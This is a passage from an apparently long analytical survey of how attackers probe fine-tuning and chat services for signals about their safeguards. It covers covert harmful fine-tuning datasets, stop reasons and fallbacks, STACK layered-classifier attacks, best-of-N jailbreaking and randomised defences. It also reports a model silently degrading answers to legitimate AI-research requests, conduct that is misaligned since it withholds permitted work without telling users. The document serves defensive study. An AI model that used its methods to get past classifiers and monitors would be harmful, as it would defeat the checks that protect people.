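| Inspects the data; rejects them or trains on them | Provider | The whole dataset, but not the customer's purpose |
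| Queries the tuned model | Attacker | His own data, the verdict, any training figures and the replies |
| Checks the conversations | Provider | The data, the queries and the replies |

At the inspection step, the provider knows more than the attacker. It can see the attacker's dataset and knows its own rule, which the attacker could not see when he chose the data. If the provider studied each dataset and then decided freely how to respond, the attacker would be the leader and the provider the follower, which reverses the usual roles.

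A provider with many customers probably applies an automatic rule that it wrote before seeing this attacker's data. The choice of rule and the attacker's first submission are therefore close to moves in a simultaneous game. Later submissions are different because the attacker has learned something from the earlier verdicts.

Papers on defences differ on when the provider makes its main move. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) assumes that the provider can act only while training the base model, before any customer data arrive, so a single defence has to cover every dataset. *Antibody* (2026) assumes that the provider also has full control over fine-tuning and can change how the model learns from customer data. Hossain and colleagues add the option of repairing the model after fine-tuning. A company that publishes its weights has to do all its defensive work before release, because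 it can't control what happens afterwards.

The provider also keeps control of the tuned model. *Surgery* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model stays on the provider's servers and the customer reaches it over the internet. The provider can therefore read the conversations, withdraw the model or close the account. It can do none of these things once an attacker has the weights.

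### What the customer learns

An attacker learns a little about the screening rule from each verdict on a dataset. The verdict is either acceptance or rejection, so it carries at most one bit, and ten verdicts can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. He may also lose his account before he receives ten.

It can be hard to work out why a fine-tuning service rejected a dataset. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on OpenAI's service in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*. At the time, OpenAI said that it would reject a dataset if too many of its examples broke the company's usage policies. When the service flagged one of their datasets, the researchers could only suspect that certain words had caused it. They removed the questions containing those words and trained on the rest.

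Some services also report the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the examples it was given. The loss is much more informative than a verdict because it varies by degrees, so the attacker can see whether a change to his data raised or lowered it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Labunets and colleagues in which attackers used reported losses to improve prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. A provider that screens only for harmful training data may miss such an attack, because the attacker is fine-tuning mainly to obtain the loss values.

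The attacker's last source of information is the tuned model's replies, which are also what most attackers want. He learns from them whether the training worked. If the provider also checks these conversations, he may learn which ones it blocks. He never sees the tuned weights, so he can't examine the result as closely as someone with an open model could.

### Harmful data that look harmless

The provider may see every example in a dataset and still not know what the customer intends. Suppose that one dataset in a thousand comes from an attacker, and that a screening rule rejects 95% of attackers' datasets and 1% of honest ones. Of 100,000 datasets, 100 come from attackers, and the rule rejects 95 of these along with 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten rejected datasets are honest. A provider that loses money whenever it turns away an honest customer may prefer a laxer rule, which accepts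 more of the attackers' datasets.

Davies and colleagues identified a deeper problem with what they call pointwise defences, which judge each training example or conversation separately. Suppose the provider rejects a dataset when more than a set number of its examples are flagged. An attacker who uses only examples that the defence doesn't flag will pass, however low that number is. To catch the attacker, the provider has to change which examples the defence flags, and it may then start flagging examples that honest customers routinely submit.

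They built datasets in which the user and the model kept to the provider's policies in every example, and each reply was one that the untuned model might well have given. The harmful information lay in a pattern across the examples, which the model learned and the attacker knew how to read. A provider using a pointwise rule, which judges each example separately, cannot tell such a dataset from an honest one, even though it can read every word of both. The two datasets therefore lie in the same information set under that rule.

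Davies and colleagues tried two versions of this attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using 1,035 training examples for each. Both tuned models correctly answered 98.4% of 61 new multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives, where guessing among four options would have scored about 25%. The researchers also built two monitors of their own, one for policy violations and one for anything suspicious. With both monitors running, the two versions still got correct answers to 96.7% and 82.0% of the questions. Two older attacks, which relied on unusual-looking codes, fell from 62.3% to 16.4% and from 90.2% to 34.4%.

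The test questions were few and allowed only four answers each, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could extract long, reliable instructions this way. Davies and colleagues say the attack isn't the most practical one available. Cruder methods can work too. The survey reports that Murphy and colleagues got past providers' moderation by mixing a very small share of harmful examples into harmless data. The result by Davies and colleagues matters because a more accurate pointwise monitor wouldn't solve the problem, since each example really is harmless on its own.

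A provider could instead look for patterns across many examples. But Davies and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, could still learn with little loss of accuracy when they made the pattern much more varied. A monitor would probably have to compare more examples to notice a more varied pattern.

Later work has moved part of the defence from screening to training. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid harmful questions and answers inside otherwise harmless examples, and several screening models became much less likely to detect them. Their training procedure therefore regulates the effect of individual tokens, so that the model can learn from the useful part of an example while resisting the harmful part. *Surgery* likewise assumes that the provider can't separate harmful examples from harmless ones and has to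 train on both.

Moving the defence into training also changes what an attacker can observe. A screening rule accepts or rejects each dataset, but when the defence is built into training, the service may accept the data and the model may still not learn what the attacker wanted to teach it. He then has to query the tuned model to find out whether his attack worked, and if it failed, he can't tell whether the defence stopped it or he used too few examples. If the service reports the training loss, he may be able to tell which before querying the model.

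## Chat services with hidden prompts and classifiers

Users of a chat service control only what they type and have no direct access to the system prompt, the model or the classifiers. They know about these only from what the service returns and what the company publishes. But services return more than text, especially to developers, whose programs must distinguish a blocked request from a server fault.

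Each signal in this table points towards one part of the defence, though each also has another possible explanation:

| What the user sees | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal in ordinary sentences | Safety training or the system prompt made the model refuse | A classifier blocked the request and the service showed a prepared message |
| A stop reason or error code for a policy violation | A classifier blocked this request | The account's earlier requests led to the block |
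| A reply that breaks off | A classifier flagged the output | A check on the input finished late |
| An unusually long wait | The service ran an extra check | The servers were busy |
| An answer from a different model | A classifier flagged this request | A flag from earlier in the conversation still applies |

### Stop reasons and error codes

The wording of a refusal can help an attacker work out which layer of defence produced it. A recipe assistant that replies that it can discuss only cooking is probably following its system prompt, but a refusal to explain nerve agents could come from almost any layer.

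Anyone with an Anthropic developer account can usually tell from the format of a response alone whether the model or a classifier stopped them. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, while a classifier's block arrives with the stop reason "refusal". Requests that fail a check on their input produce an error code instead. However, Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, from June 2026, suggests that some of the model's own refusals may also carry the "refusal" stop reason.

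The response also shows what kind of harm the classifier flagged. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, the development of competing language models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and other harms. With the addition of blocks that have no category and responses that aren't blocked, there are seven possible results. The response can therefore carry up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, compared with at most one bit for a fine-tuning service's verdict on a dataset. The attacker doesn't learn which words triggered the classifier or how close the prompt came to passing.

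Google's Gemini returns a code when a filter rejects a prompt and no code when the prompt passes. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists one code for prohibited content and two that cover other or unspecified reasons. A user can therefore tell that a filter stopped his prompt before the model answered, but he may not learn why. Google also documents a finish reason and a list of safety ratings for each reply, with at most one rating per category of harm. If a rating rose or fell as the attacker changed his prompt, he would have a graded signal, like the training loss that some fine-tuning services report.

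The signal an attacker gets from OpenAI depends on their contract. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that customers whose suspicious traffic exceeds certain thresholds may temporarily lose access to the company's most cyber-capable models. Their requests then return the error code "cyber_policy". Because the block depends on accumulated traffic, the customer can't easily tell which prompt caused it. If a customer has an agreement that OpenAI won't retain their data, OpenAI may also reject individual requests with this code, presumably because it can't review their past traffic. These customers therefore get more precise information about OpenAI's classifiers than others do.

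### Interruptions, delays and changes of model

Most chat services stream their replies, sending the text piece by piece as the model writes it. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply before the first word or partway through. A reply that stops partway through suggests that the request passed any check that had to finish before the model began writing. The user also keeps whatever text had already arrived, even though Anthropic tells developers to discard it.

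OpenAI sometimes avoids this by holding the reply back. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company may delay a reply while it runs additional checks. If the reply fails them, the user sees none of it. But a late reply suggests that something about the request or the user attracted attention, even though the answer passed. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* also tells ordinary ChatGPT users about these delays, and adds that a notice of an extra check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

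A delay is a noisy signal, because replies can be slow for other reasons. Suppose 90% of requests that undergo an extra check are noticeably slow, and 10% of other requests are too. One slow reply then multiplies the odds that a check ran by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the attacker sends the same prompt three times and every reply is slow, the odds rise by a factor of 9³ = 729, provided the service treats the prompt the same way each time and the other causes of delay are independent. He can therefore detect the check despite the noise by sending more queries. However, OpenAI may be checking his account rather than the prompt, since it describes the delay as a step against users who may be breaking its rules.

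Some services pass a flagged request to a less capable model, called a fallback. Anthropic's apps do this openly, with a notice that the model has changed and a label naming the one that answered. The choice of fallback can also reveal which type of classifier flagged the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Requests for help with developing advanced language models also go to Opus 5, so a user who sees that name can't tell which of these two topics was flagged. Opus 5.5 blocks attempts to extract its reasoning instead of passing them to a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the same division between cybersecurity and biology for its Fable models.

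Developers have to enable fallbacks themselves. If they do, the response gives both models' names and the category of the block, and a usage record lists every attempt. Anthropic says only a classifier's block triggers a fallback, so the model's own refusal can't have caused a new fallback.

A user can still misread these signals. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and search results, so they may react to text the user never typed. The company also says it is factoring in how far it trusts an account, so a result from one account may not hold for another. After a developer's conversation falls back to a second model, the service may send later turns straight to that model for about an hour. If one of those turns goes through, the attacker still doesn't know whether the first model's classifiers would have passed it.

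OpenAI's early fallbacks were harder to notice. In early 2026, it began passing suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* stated that request logs would show which model had responded. At the time, only the latest test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice, and the company promised to add one to its other products within days. Until then, someone who didn't read the logs might have noticed only worse answers.

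### Token probabilities

Before a language model produces each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services have shared some of these probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explained how developers could obtain the logarithm of the probability of each chosen token, and of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position.

Token probabilities would give a jailbreaker some of the feedback he gets from open weights. If a change to the prompt lowers the chance of a refusal from 99.9% to 99%, the replies will probably look the same, but the token probabilities would show that the chance of a reply opening without a refusal had risen tenfold.

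Token probabilities can also reveal something about the model's construction. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) studied what an outsider could extract from services that returned them. In the last step of the calculation, the model turns an internal list of h numbers, g(x), into one score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = W g(x),

where W is a table of numbers with l rows and h columns. The scores then determine the probabilities. Since l is normally much larger than h, the scores have far less freedom than their number suggests: every list of scores is a combination of the same h columns. Someone who could see enough complete lists could therefore work out h, which is the width of the model's internal representation. He could also recover W, except for an unknown h × h change of coordinates, because different choices of W and g can produce identical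 scores. The paper begins with this idealised case and then considers services that return less.

Even complete success would show a jailbreaker only the model's width and last layer, and nothing about the system prompt or any separate classifier.

OpenAI has since restricted access to token probabilities. A discussion on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message from its GPT-5 models that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", which are models that write out private reasoning before they answer. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 still returned the probabilities with reasoning switched off, except when the output had to follow a fixed format. The restriction may therefore have more to do with reasoning than with the 2024 attack. Google still documents a field for log probabilities in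 Gemini's responses.

### System prompts and system cards

The system prompt is part of the text the model reads, so the model can repeat it, and users have often got chatbots to do so. In February 2023, within days of Microsoft announcing its Bing chatbot, users extracted its hidden instructions, which Microsoft confirmed were genuine. Some companies now publish their prompts. Anthropic began doing so for its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI for Grok in 2025.

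An attacker who extracts a prompt can't be sure it is genuine, because a model can make up plausible instructions. If he gets the same long text word for word in several new conversations, it is probably real. If the company publishes the prompt, he doesn't have this doubt, but he learns only what the company's own app used at that time. Anthropic's published prompts, for example, don't include those that developers write for their own products built on Claude.

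A defender should therefore assume that attackers know the system prompt, and make sure the defence doesn't depend on keeping the prompt secret. Attackers who know the prompt still observe only part of the defence, since the prompt needn't mention the classifiers.

Companies also describe their safeguards in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. An attacker can usually learn from these what kinds of safeguards exist, but not exactly which requests trigger them. In June 2026, one system card disclosed a safeguard that users could not see operating. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that, according to the 319-page card, Fable 5 would give worse answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the passage, which adds that Fable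 5 would not pass these requests to another model.

This reverses the usual position of a jailbreaker, who sees whether his attempt worked but doesn't know the rule behind the result. Fable's users knew roughly what the rule was but couldn't tell when the company had applied it to them, because a poor answer could also occur without the safeguard. Someone trying to get round the safeguard would learn little from each attempt unless he could judge the answer's quality independently.

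An honest researcher has the same problem, and can't report a mistaken block without knowing it occurred. AI researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, objected within hours. Anthropic had estimated that the restriction would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but it apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

Anthropic's explanation shows what it had gained from secrecy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic added that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. This makes sense if attackers look for harmful requests that the classifier narrowly misses. When they can see which requests it blocks, the company has to block more of the requests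 that resemble dangerous ones, including more harmless ones. Goldman reported Anthropic's warning that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

### Why it matters which layer blocked the attacker

Suppose a service has two layers of defence and the attacker has a large supply of candidate attacks. One candidate in 100 gets past the first layer and one in 100 gets past the second. The layers are independent, so passing one does not make a candidate more likely to pass the other.

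When each try succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p tries on average. An attacker who sees only the final verdict needs a single candidate that passes both layers. A candidate does so with probability 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000, so the attacker needs 10,000 tries on average.

If the attacker can see each layer's verdict and can combine a solution to one layer with a solution to the other, he can work on the layers one at a time. He needs 100 tries on average to get past the first layer, then keeps that solution and spends another 100 on the second. The total of 200 is one-fiftieth of the number he would need if he couldn't see which layer stopped him.

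An attacker who sees only the final verdict needs more tries because he can't tell a candidate that passes the first layer and fails the second from one that fails the first. The two cases are in the same information set, so he discards the useful candidate along with the useless one. The gap widens with every layer. With three layers, he needs 1,000,000 tries if he sees only the final verdict and 300 if he sees each layer's verdict.

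The figure of 200 assumes that the service stops checking a request once one layer blocks it. If the service instead ran both layers on every request and revealed both verdicts, the attacker could search for the two solutions at once and would need only about 150 tries.

If the layers in this calculation had identical weaknesses, any candidate that passed one would pass the other, and 100 tries would be enough whether or not the attacker saw each layer's verdict. Hiding each layer's verdict therefore helps most when the layers have different weaknesses, which is also when a second layer adds the most protection.

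Solutions may also interfere with each other when the attacker combines them. If only one pair in ten works, and he starts again with a new pair after each failure, he needs about 2,000 tries. If only one in 50 works, he is back to about 10,000. He can reduce both numbers by reusing old solutions in new pairs. Real attackers also improve their candidates as they go instead of guessing blindly, so these numbers illustrate how much the signal helps but don't predict how many tries a real attack would take.

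### An attack on layered safeguards

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built several layered defences and attacked them. The team came mainly from the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute. In each pipeline, the attacker had to get past a classifier that screened the request, the open model Qwen3-14B, which answered it, and another classifier that screened the answer.

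They made the classifiers unusually strict by setting each pipeline to reject 15% of harmless requests, which they acknowledge is far too many for most real services. They counted an attack as successful only if a judging model gave the answer its highest rating for harmfulness.

The best pipeline used Gemma 2, a general-purpose model from Google, prompted with a few examples to act as a classifier. It did better than a pipeline built on ShieldGemma, a safety classifier derived from Gemma 2. The researchers tested the best pipeline on ClearHarm, a set of requests whose answers could help someone cause severe harm. PAP, the strongest of three earlier attacks they tried, never succeeded, but their own attack, STACK, succeeded on 71% of the requests.

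STACK assumes that the attacker can tell which of the three stages stopped him but can't see inside any of them. Like the attacker in the two-layer example, he attacks each stage separately and combines the results. The parts of the attack interfered with each other. When the researchers removed the classifiers, STACK did worse against the model than PAP did. They also tried four combinations of parts that had each worked separately, and the results varied. The best combination got answers to 71% of requests, counting a request as answered if any of the 40 versions allowed worked.

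The gap between 0% and 71% doesn't measure the value of knowing which layer refused, because PAP doesn't adapt to feedback and wasn't designed to get past classifiers. Measuring that value would require running the same adaptive attack twice, once with the refusing layer visible and once with it hidden.

Another version of the attack is for an attacker who can't tell which stage blocked him. He develops it on a surrogate pipeline. In the test, the surrogate used simpler classifiers based on a different model, but the attack still succeeded against the target on 33% of the ClearHarm requests. It took 15 hours of computing on a high-end chip, compared with 507 for the first version, and a company monitoring its traffic would be less likely to notice it.

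McKenzie and colleagues present the 33% as early evidence that an attack is feasible without access to the target pipeline. But to save time, they chose their best candidates by testing them on the target's individual components, which this attacker couldn't have done. They point out that the attacker could test combinations on the whole pipeline instead. That would take more queries and might not produce equally good candidates, so 33% may overstate what the attacker would achieve.

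The test pipelines also differed from commercial ones. Their classifiers were fairly small open models, and the output classifier checked only complete answers. Many companies check the answer as it streams, and the researchers expect their transfer attack to fail against such a classifier. They report finding weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately, but the 71% and 33% success rates come only from their own pipelines. STACK succeeded less often against those pipelines than PAP did against the model alone, so the classifiers gave some protection.

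One recommended defence is to make all refusals look alike, whichever component produced them. For example, the main model can write the refusal whenever a classifier blocks a request. Timing can also reveal which component refused, because a request that the input classifier blocks never reaches the model and may get a faster refusal. A company can prevent this by running flagged requests through every stage, which uses extra computing only on those requests.

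Attacks that transfer from a surrogate are harder to prevent. The researchers recommend that companies avoid giving outsiders access to their classifiers or closely related models, whether by publishing the weights or by offering a separate moderation service. They also suggest training the classifiers on private data, or building them from a model that only the company has, so that an attacker's surrogate is less likely to share their weaknesses.

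When McKenzie and colleagues wrote, Claude Opus 4's developer interface disclosed which component had blocked a request, and in late 2026 Anthropic still returned classifier blocks and the model's own refusals in different formats. Honest developers use the category of a block to choose a fallback or to find out why a harmless request failed, so hiding the difference would make their work harder. Removing only the category wouldn't hide which component blocked the request, because only a classifier can trigger a fallback to another model, and an attacker could recognise this from the name of the model that answered. If Anthropic removed the name too, the reply would still start later than usual, because the second model can't begin until the first model's attempt ends.

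## Random sampling and randomised safeguards

A service's defences can involve randomness at several points, and how much an attacker gains by trying again depends on how long each random choice lasts. Some choices last for a single query, as when the service samples new words for every reply or picks a classifier afresh. Others last longer, as when the company assigns each account a secret configuration or changes the configuration every week. A defender can use both kinds. Yang (2018) proposed spam and intrusion detectors that do so in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*. The detectors use randomness in training, which stays in the finished model, and again when checking an input.

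### Repeating an attack and switching attacks

In the two-safeguard example, suppose the defender chooses by tossing a fair coin. If it tosses once and keeps the result, the attacker succeeds within two tries, because one failure reveals which safeguard is running. He can then reuse the working attack until the configuration changes.

If the defender tosses again for every query, each try succeeds with probability 1/2 whichever attack he uses. In seven tries he succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)⁷ ≈ 99.2%, but he never has an attack he can rely on. His chance of at least one success is:

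| Draw | Tries | Repeats one attack | Switches after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Kept | 7 | 50% | 100% |
| Redrawn | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Redrawn | 7 | 99.2% | 99.2% |

A kept draw therefore holds up better than a redrawn one against an attacker who only repeats the same attempt, but worse against one who reacts to failure or wants many answers. Getting 100 answers takes an average of 100.5 tries against a kept draw and 200 against a redrawn one.

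Keeping a draw does limit how far an attack spreads if the company draws separately for each account. If an attacker publishes an attack that worked on his own account, it will always fail on about half of the others. If the company redraws the safeguard instead, the same attack works half the time on every account.

### The retry formula

If each try succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is

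1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

At s = 0.01, an attacker reaches an even chance after 69 tries and a 99% chance after 459.

The tries have to differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that they had broken this condition in their own experiments. They had sent one fixed prompt 100 times to a model with sampling switched off, so all 100 tries were copies of the same attempt. They reran everything with sampling on and now recommend counting the distinct replies a test produces.

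The formula also needs the value of s for the particular request, and using an average over many requests can give a badly wrong result. On the model Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues compared two defences against 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. SAGE, which instructs the model to assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual tries, and LlamaGuard-3-8B, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. If every request had the average success rate, the attacker would have got answers to about 18 requests under SAGE and 99 under LlamaGuard, but the actual numbers were 12 under SAGE and 10 under LlamaGuard.

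The classifier did so much better than its average suggests because it classifies a fixed prompt the same way every time. Most requests stayed blocked however often the attacker sent them. The few that got past the classifier succeeded often, since the undefended model answered this kind of prompt about half the time. If 10 out of 100 requests each succeeded on 44% of tries and the other 90 never did, the average would be the same 4.4%.

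### Attacks by repeated sampling

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an automated attack that sends random variations of a harmful request until the model answers one. The attacker needs to see only the replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, 41% when the attacker could try 100 variations, and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% with 10,000, and a run of 100 tries on that model cost $9 and succeeded on 50% of requests. Both models are now several generations old, and the researchers counted answers with relevant but incomplete information as successes.

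They then sent each successful prompt another 100 times. With ordinary sampling, the prompts worked on 46.0% of repeats on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 14.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so many of the original successes were partly luck. With sampling switched off, prompts tended to either work consistently or fail consistently, much as they would against a kept draw. Some variation remained because the companies' servers introduce small numerical differences.

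The attack still worked with sampling switched off, because each new variation gave the attacker another chance. Success rates on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates new variations from repeats of an old one. Let p be the probability that a given variation works on a single send. If the attacker tries N variations of a request and sends each M times, he succeeds with probability

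1 − [average of (1 − p)ᴹ]ᴺ,

where the average runs over all the variations he might draw. Suppose that half of them always work and half never do. Sending one variation seven times succeeds with probability 1/2, while sending seven different ones succeeds with probability 99.2%. If every variation instead works half the time, the two plans do equally well. For a fixed number of queries, a new variation is never worse than a repeat, although Biroli found that some repetition can save computing.

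Companies would like to predict what 10,000 tries will achieve from a smaller test. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law in the number of tries N, −log(success rate) = aN⁻ᵇ, to their results. Using only the first 1,000 tries, they predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why such a curve appears even though the chance of failing on any single request shrinks exponentially with more tries. The curve can arise from averaging over requests of very different difficulty, because attacks on easy requests succeed early and progress slows as the hard ones remain.

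Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change from power-law to exponential progress when the attack pushes the model strongly enough towards unsafe answers. Biroli disputes both patterns, arguing that the exponent of the supposed power law changes as N grows and that the exponential phase may come from the limited set of test requests. Once only the hardest few requests are left, the curve follows the retry formula for those requests.

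Biroli's own model has five parameters. When fitted to at most 100 variations per request, it predicted the results at 10,000 variations on open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of these tests added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a closed service can't do. A smaller test with altered text gave a similar pattern.

### Learning from noisy results

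An attacker who wants a better attack, and not just more tries, has to find out which of his variants works best. Against a deterministic defence, one query per variant shows whether it passes. Against a randomised one, he has to estimate and compare pass rates. The usual approximation for the number of queries per variant is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To tell a 50% pass rate from a 60% one, he needs 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385 queries per variant, or 770 in all.

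An attacker who wants only one answer has little reason to run the queries needed to tell which of two attack variants works better, because even the worse one would get him an answer after two tries on average. The same is true of much weaker attacks. Telling a 1% pass rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 queries per variant, and by then even the worse variant will have succeeded about 23 times.

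Noise creates far more work for an attacker who needs a reliable attack, perhaps to sell it, or who improves his prompt in many small steps and has to judge each one. He can reduce that work by accepting more mistakes or by finding a more informative signal, such as token probabilities.

### When the attacker sees the draw

Randomising gained the defender nothing in the two-safeguard example when the attacker could see the draw. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, give the general argument for a defender who places sensors in a network. Let σ(z) be the probability of drawing configuration z, and let V(z) be the defender's payoff when the attacker sees z and responds as well as he can. If the attacker always sees the draw, the defender's expected payoff is

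Σ σ(z)V(z).

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest V(z). The defender would do at least as well by always running its best single configuration.

One of their examples has two routes to two targets and a single perfect sensor. An undetected intrusion gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, and a detected one gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. Suppose the defender puts the sensor on each route with probability 1/2. An attacker who knows only these probabilities does best by using both routes. The sensor catches one intrusion and misses the other, so the attacker gets 2 and the defender gets 0. If the attacker can see where the sensor is, he uses only the unguarded route, which gives him 3 and the defender −1.

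The defender can also lose out when the attacker sees only part of the draw. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) considers a game with two guards and four targets. An attack on target 1 or 2 gives the defender 1 if a guard is there and −2 if not. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. The attacker's payoffs are the opposite. Without a leak, the defender does best to guard targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, which gives it an expected payoff of 0 wherever the attacker strikes.

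Now let the attacker see whether target 1 has a guard. The defender's payoff then depends on which targets it guards together:

| How the defender pairs the guards | No leak | Status of target 1 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, otherwise 3 and 4 | 0 | −4/3 |
| The same coverage, spread over all six pairs | 0 | −8/9 |
| Always target 1, plus target 2 (5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −1/3 | −1/3 |

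With the pairing in the top row, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 have none. Spreading the same coverage over all six pairs weakens this clue. The arrangement in the bottom row, which Xu and colleagues show to be the best possible, removes it, because seeing a guard who is always at target 1 tells the attacker nothing about where the other guard is. However, the defender does worse with this arrangement when there is no leak.

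A chat service can have the same problem. Suppose it assigns each account a hidden classifier and a fallback model whose name users can see. If each classifier has its own fallback, users can infer the classifier from the name. The company could instead draw the two independently, or use one fallback for everyone.

A leak matters only if the attacker can still use what he learned. When the service picks a classifier at random after each prompt arrives, he can't know which one he will face when he writes the prompt, unless he can predict the service's random numbers. But if the service picks once per conversation, he can open with a harmless question, look for signs of which classifier is running, and then choose his attack.

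### Randomised defences

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, based a defence on the observation that some jailbreaks stop working after small changes to their text. When they replaced 10% of the characters in the strings that the automated attack GCG adds to a request, the attack's success rate fell below 1% on two open models. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in every copy, and runs each one through the model. A judging function then classifies each reply as harmful or not, and SmoothLLM returns a reply that matches the majority verdict.

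If each altered copy independently gets a safe reply with probability α, the chance that a vote among N copies has a safe result is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With α = 0.8, a single copy fails 20% of the time and a vote among nine fails only 2.0% of the time. Voting makes things worse if most copies fail. With α = 0.4, a single copy is safe 40% of the time, but the vote is safe only 27% of the time.

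The vote is also still a redrawn defence, because SmoothLLM alters the copies afresh whenever the attacker resends his prompt. He reaches a 99% chance of success after 21 tries against a single altered copy and after 233 against the nine-copy vote. The vote therefore improves on a single copy but does not guarantee safety against an attacker who can keep trying.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, found the same weakness in a similar defence for image classifiers, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote over the results. They compared it with a version that reused the same noise patterns every time. The two did equally well on average against a single attempt. When an attacker kept resubmitting the same image, the randomised version's accuracy fell steadily while the fixed version's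 stayed level. The protection came from voting over many copies, which doesn't require fresh randomness.

Another of their results, however, favours randomness. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise but only 67% with one fixed pattern, presumably because an attack can exploit the weaknesses of a pattern that the defence always uses. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%. The tests did not let the attacker submit the finished image repeatedly, so they show how much fresh noise helps against a careful search, but not against an attacker who keeps retrying.

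For language models, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed rewording each copy of a prompt while keeping its meaning. Zhang and colleagues later tested a version of this defence that paraphrases the prompt five times and votes. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of single tries from 50% to 33%, but cut the share of requests that succeeded within 100 tries by only two percentage points. Results on Qwen2.5-7B were similar. The defence did much better on Gemma-2-9B, cutting that share from 97% to 54%. The tests favoured the defence because its judge was given the original request without the attacker's disguise, which a real defender wouldn't have.

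A defender may also randomise without meaning to. SAGE has the model judge a request and answer it in a single reply, so each new try samples a new verdict. SelfDefend has a separate model judge the request, with sampling switched off. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues counted how many of 100 requests succeeded within 100 tries, with the main model's sampling on and then off. The number fell from 59 to 16 under SAGE, from 21 to 13 under SelfDefend, and from 96 to 83 with no defence. Much of the attacker's success against SAGE therefore depended on sampling new verdicts. The same pattern appeared on two other models of similar size, but the difference between the defences was not statistically clear on a 70-billion-parameter model.

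They recommend screening requests with a separate, deterministic call. This stops an attacker from retrying one prompt until the verdict changes, but each new wording is still a new attempt. Of 100 requests sent to LlamaGuard-3, the attacker got answers to 13 when he sent one disguised version of each, and to 57 when he also varied the wording.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical guarantee for a newer randomised defence and reports that it also resists attacks adapted to it. A guarantee about one submission doesn't by itself limit what an attacker can achieve over a thousand submissions, unless the chance of failure on each one is extremely small.

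### What randomness costs ordinary users

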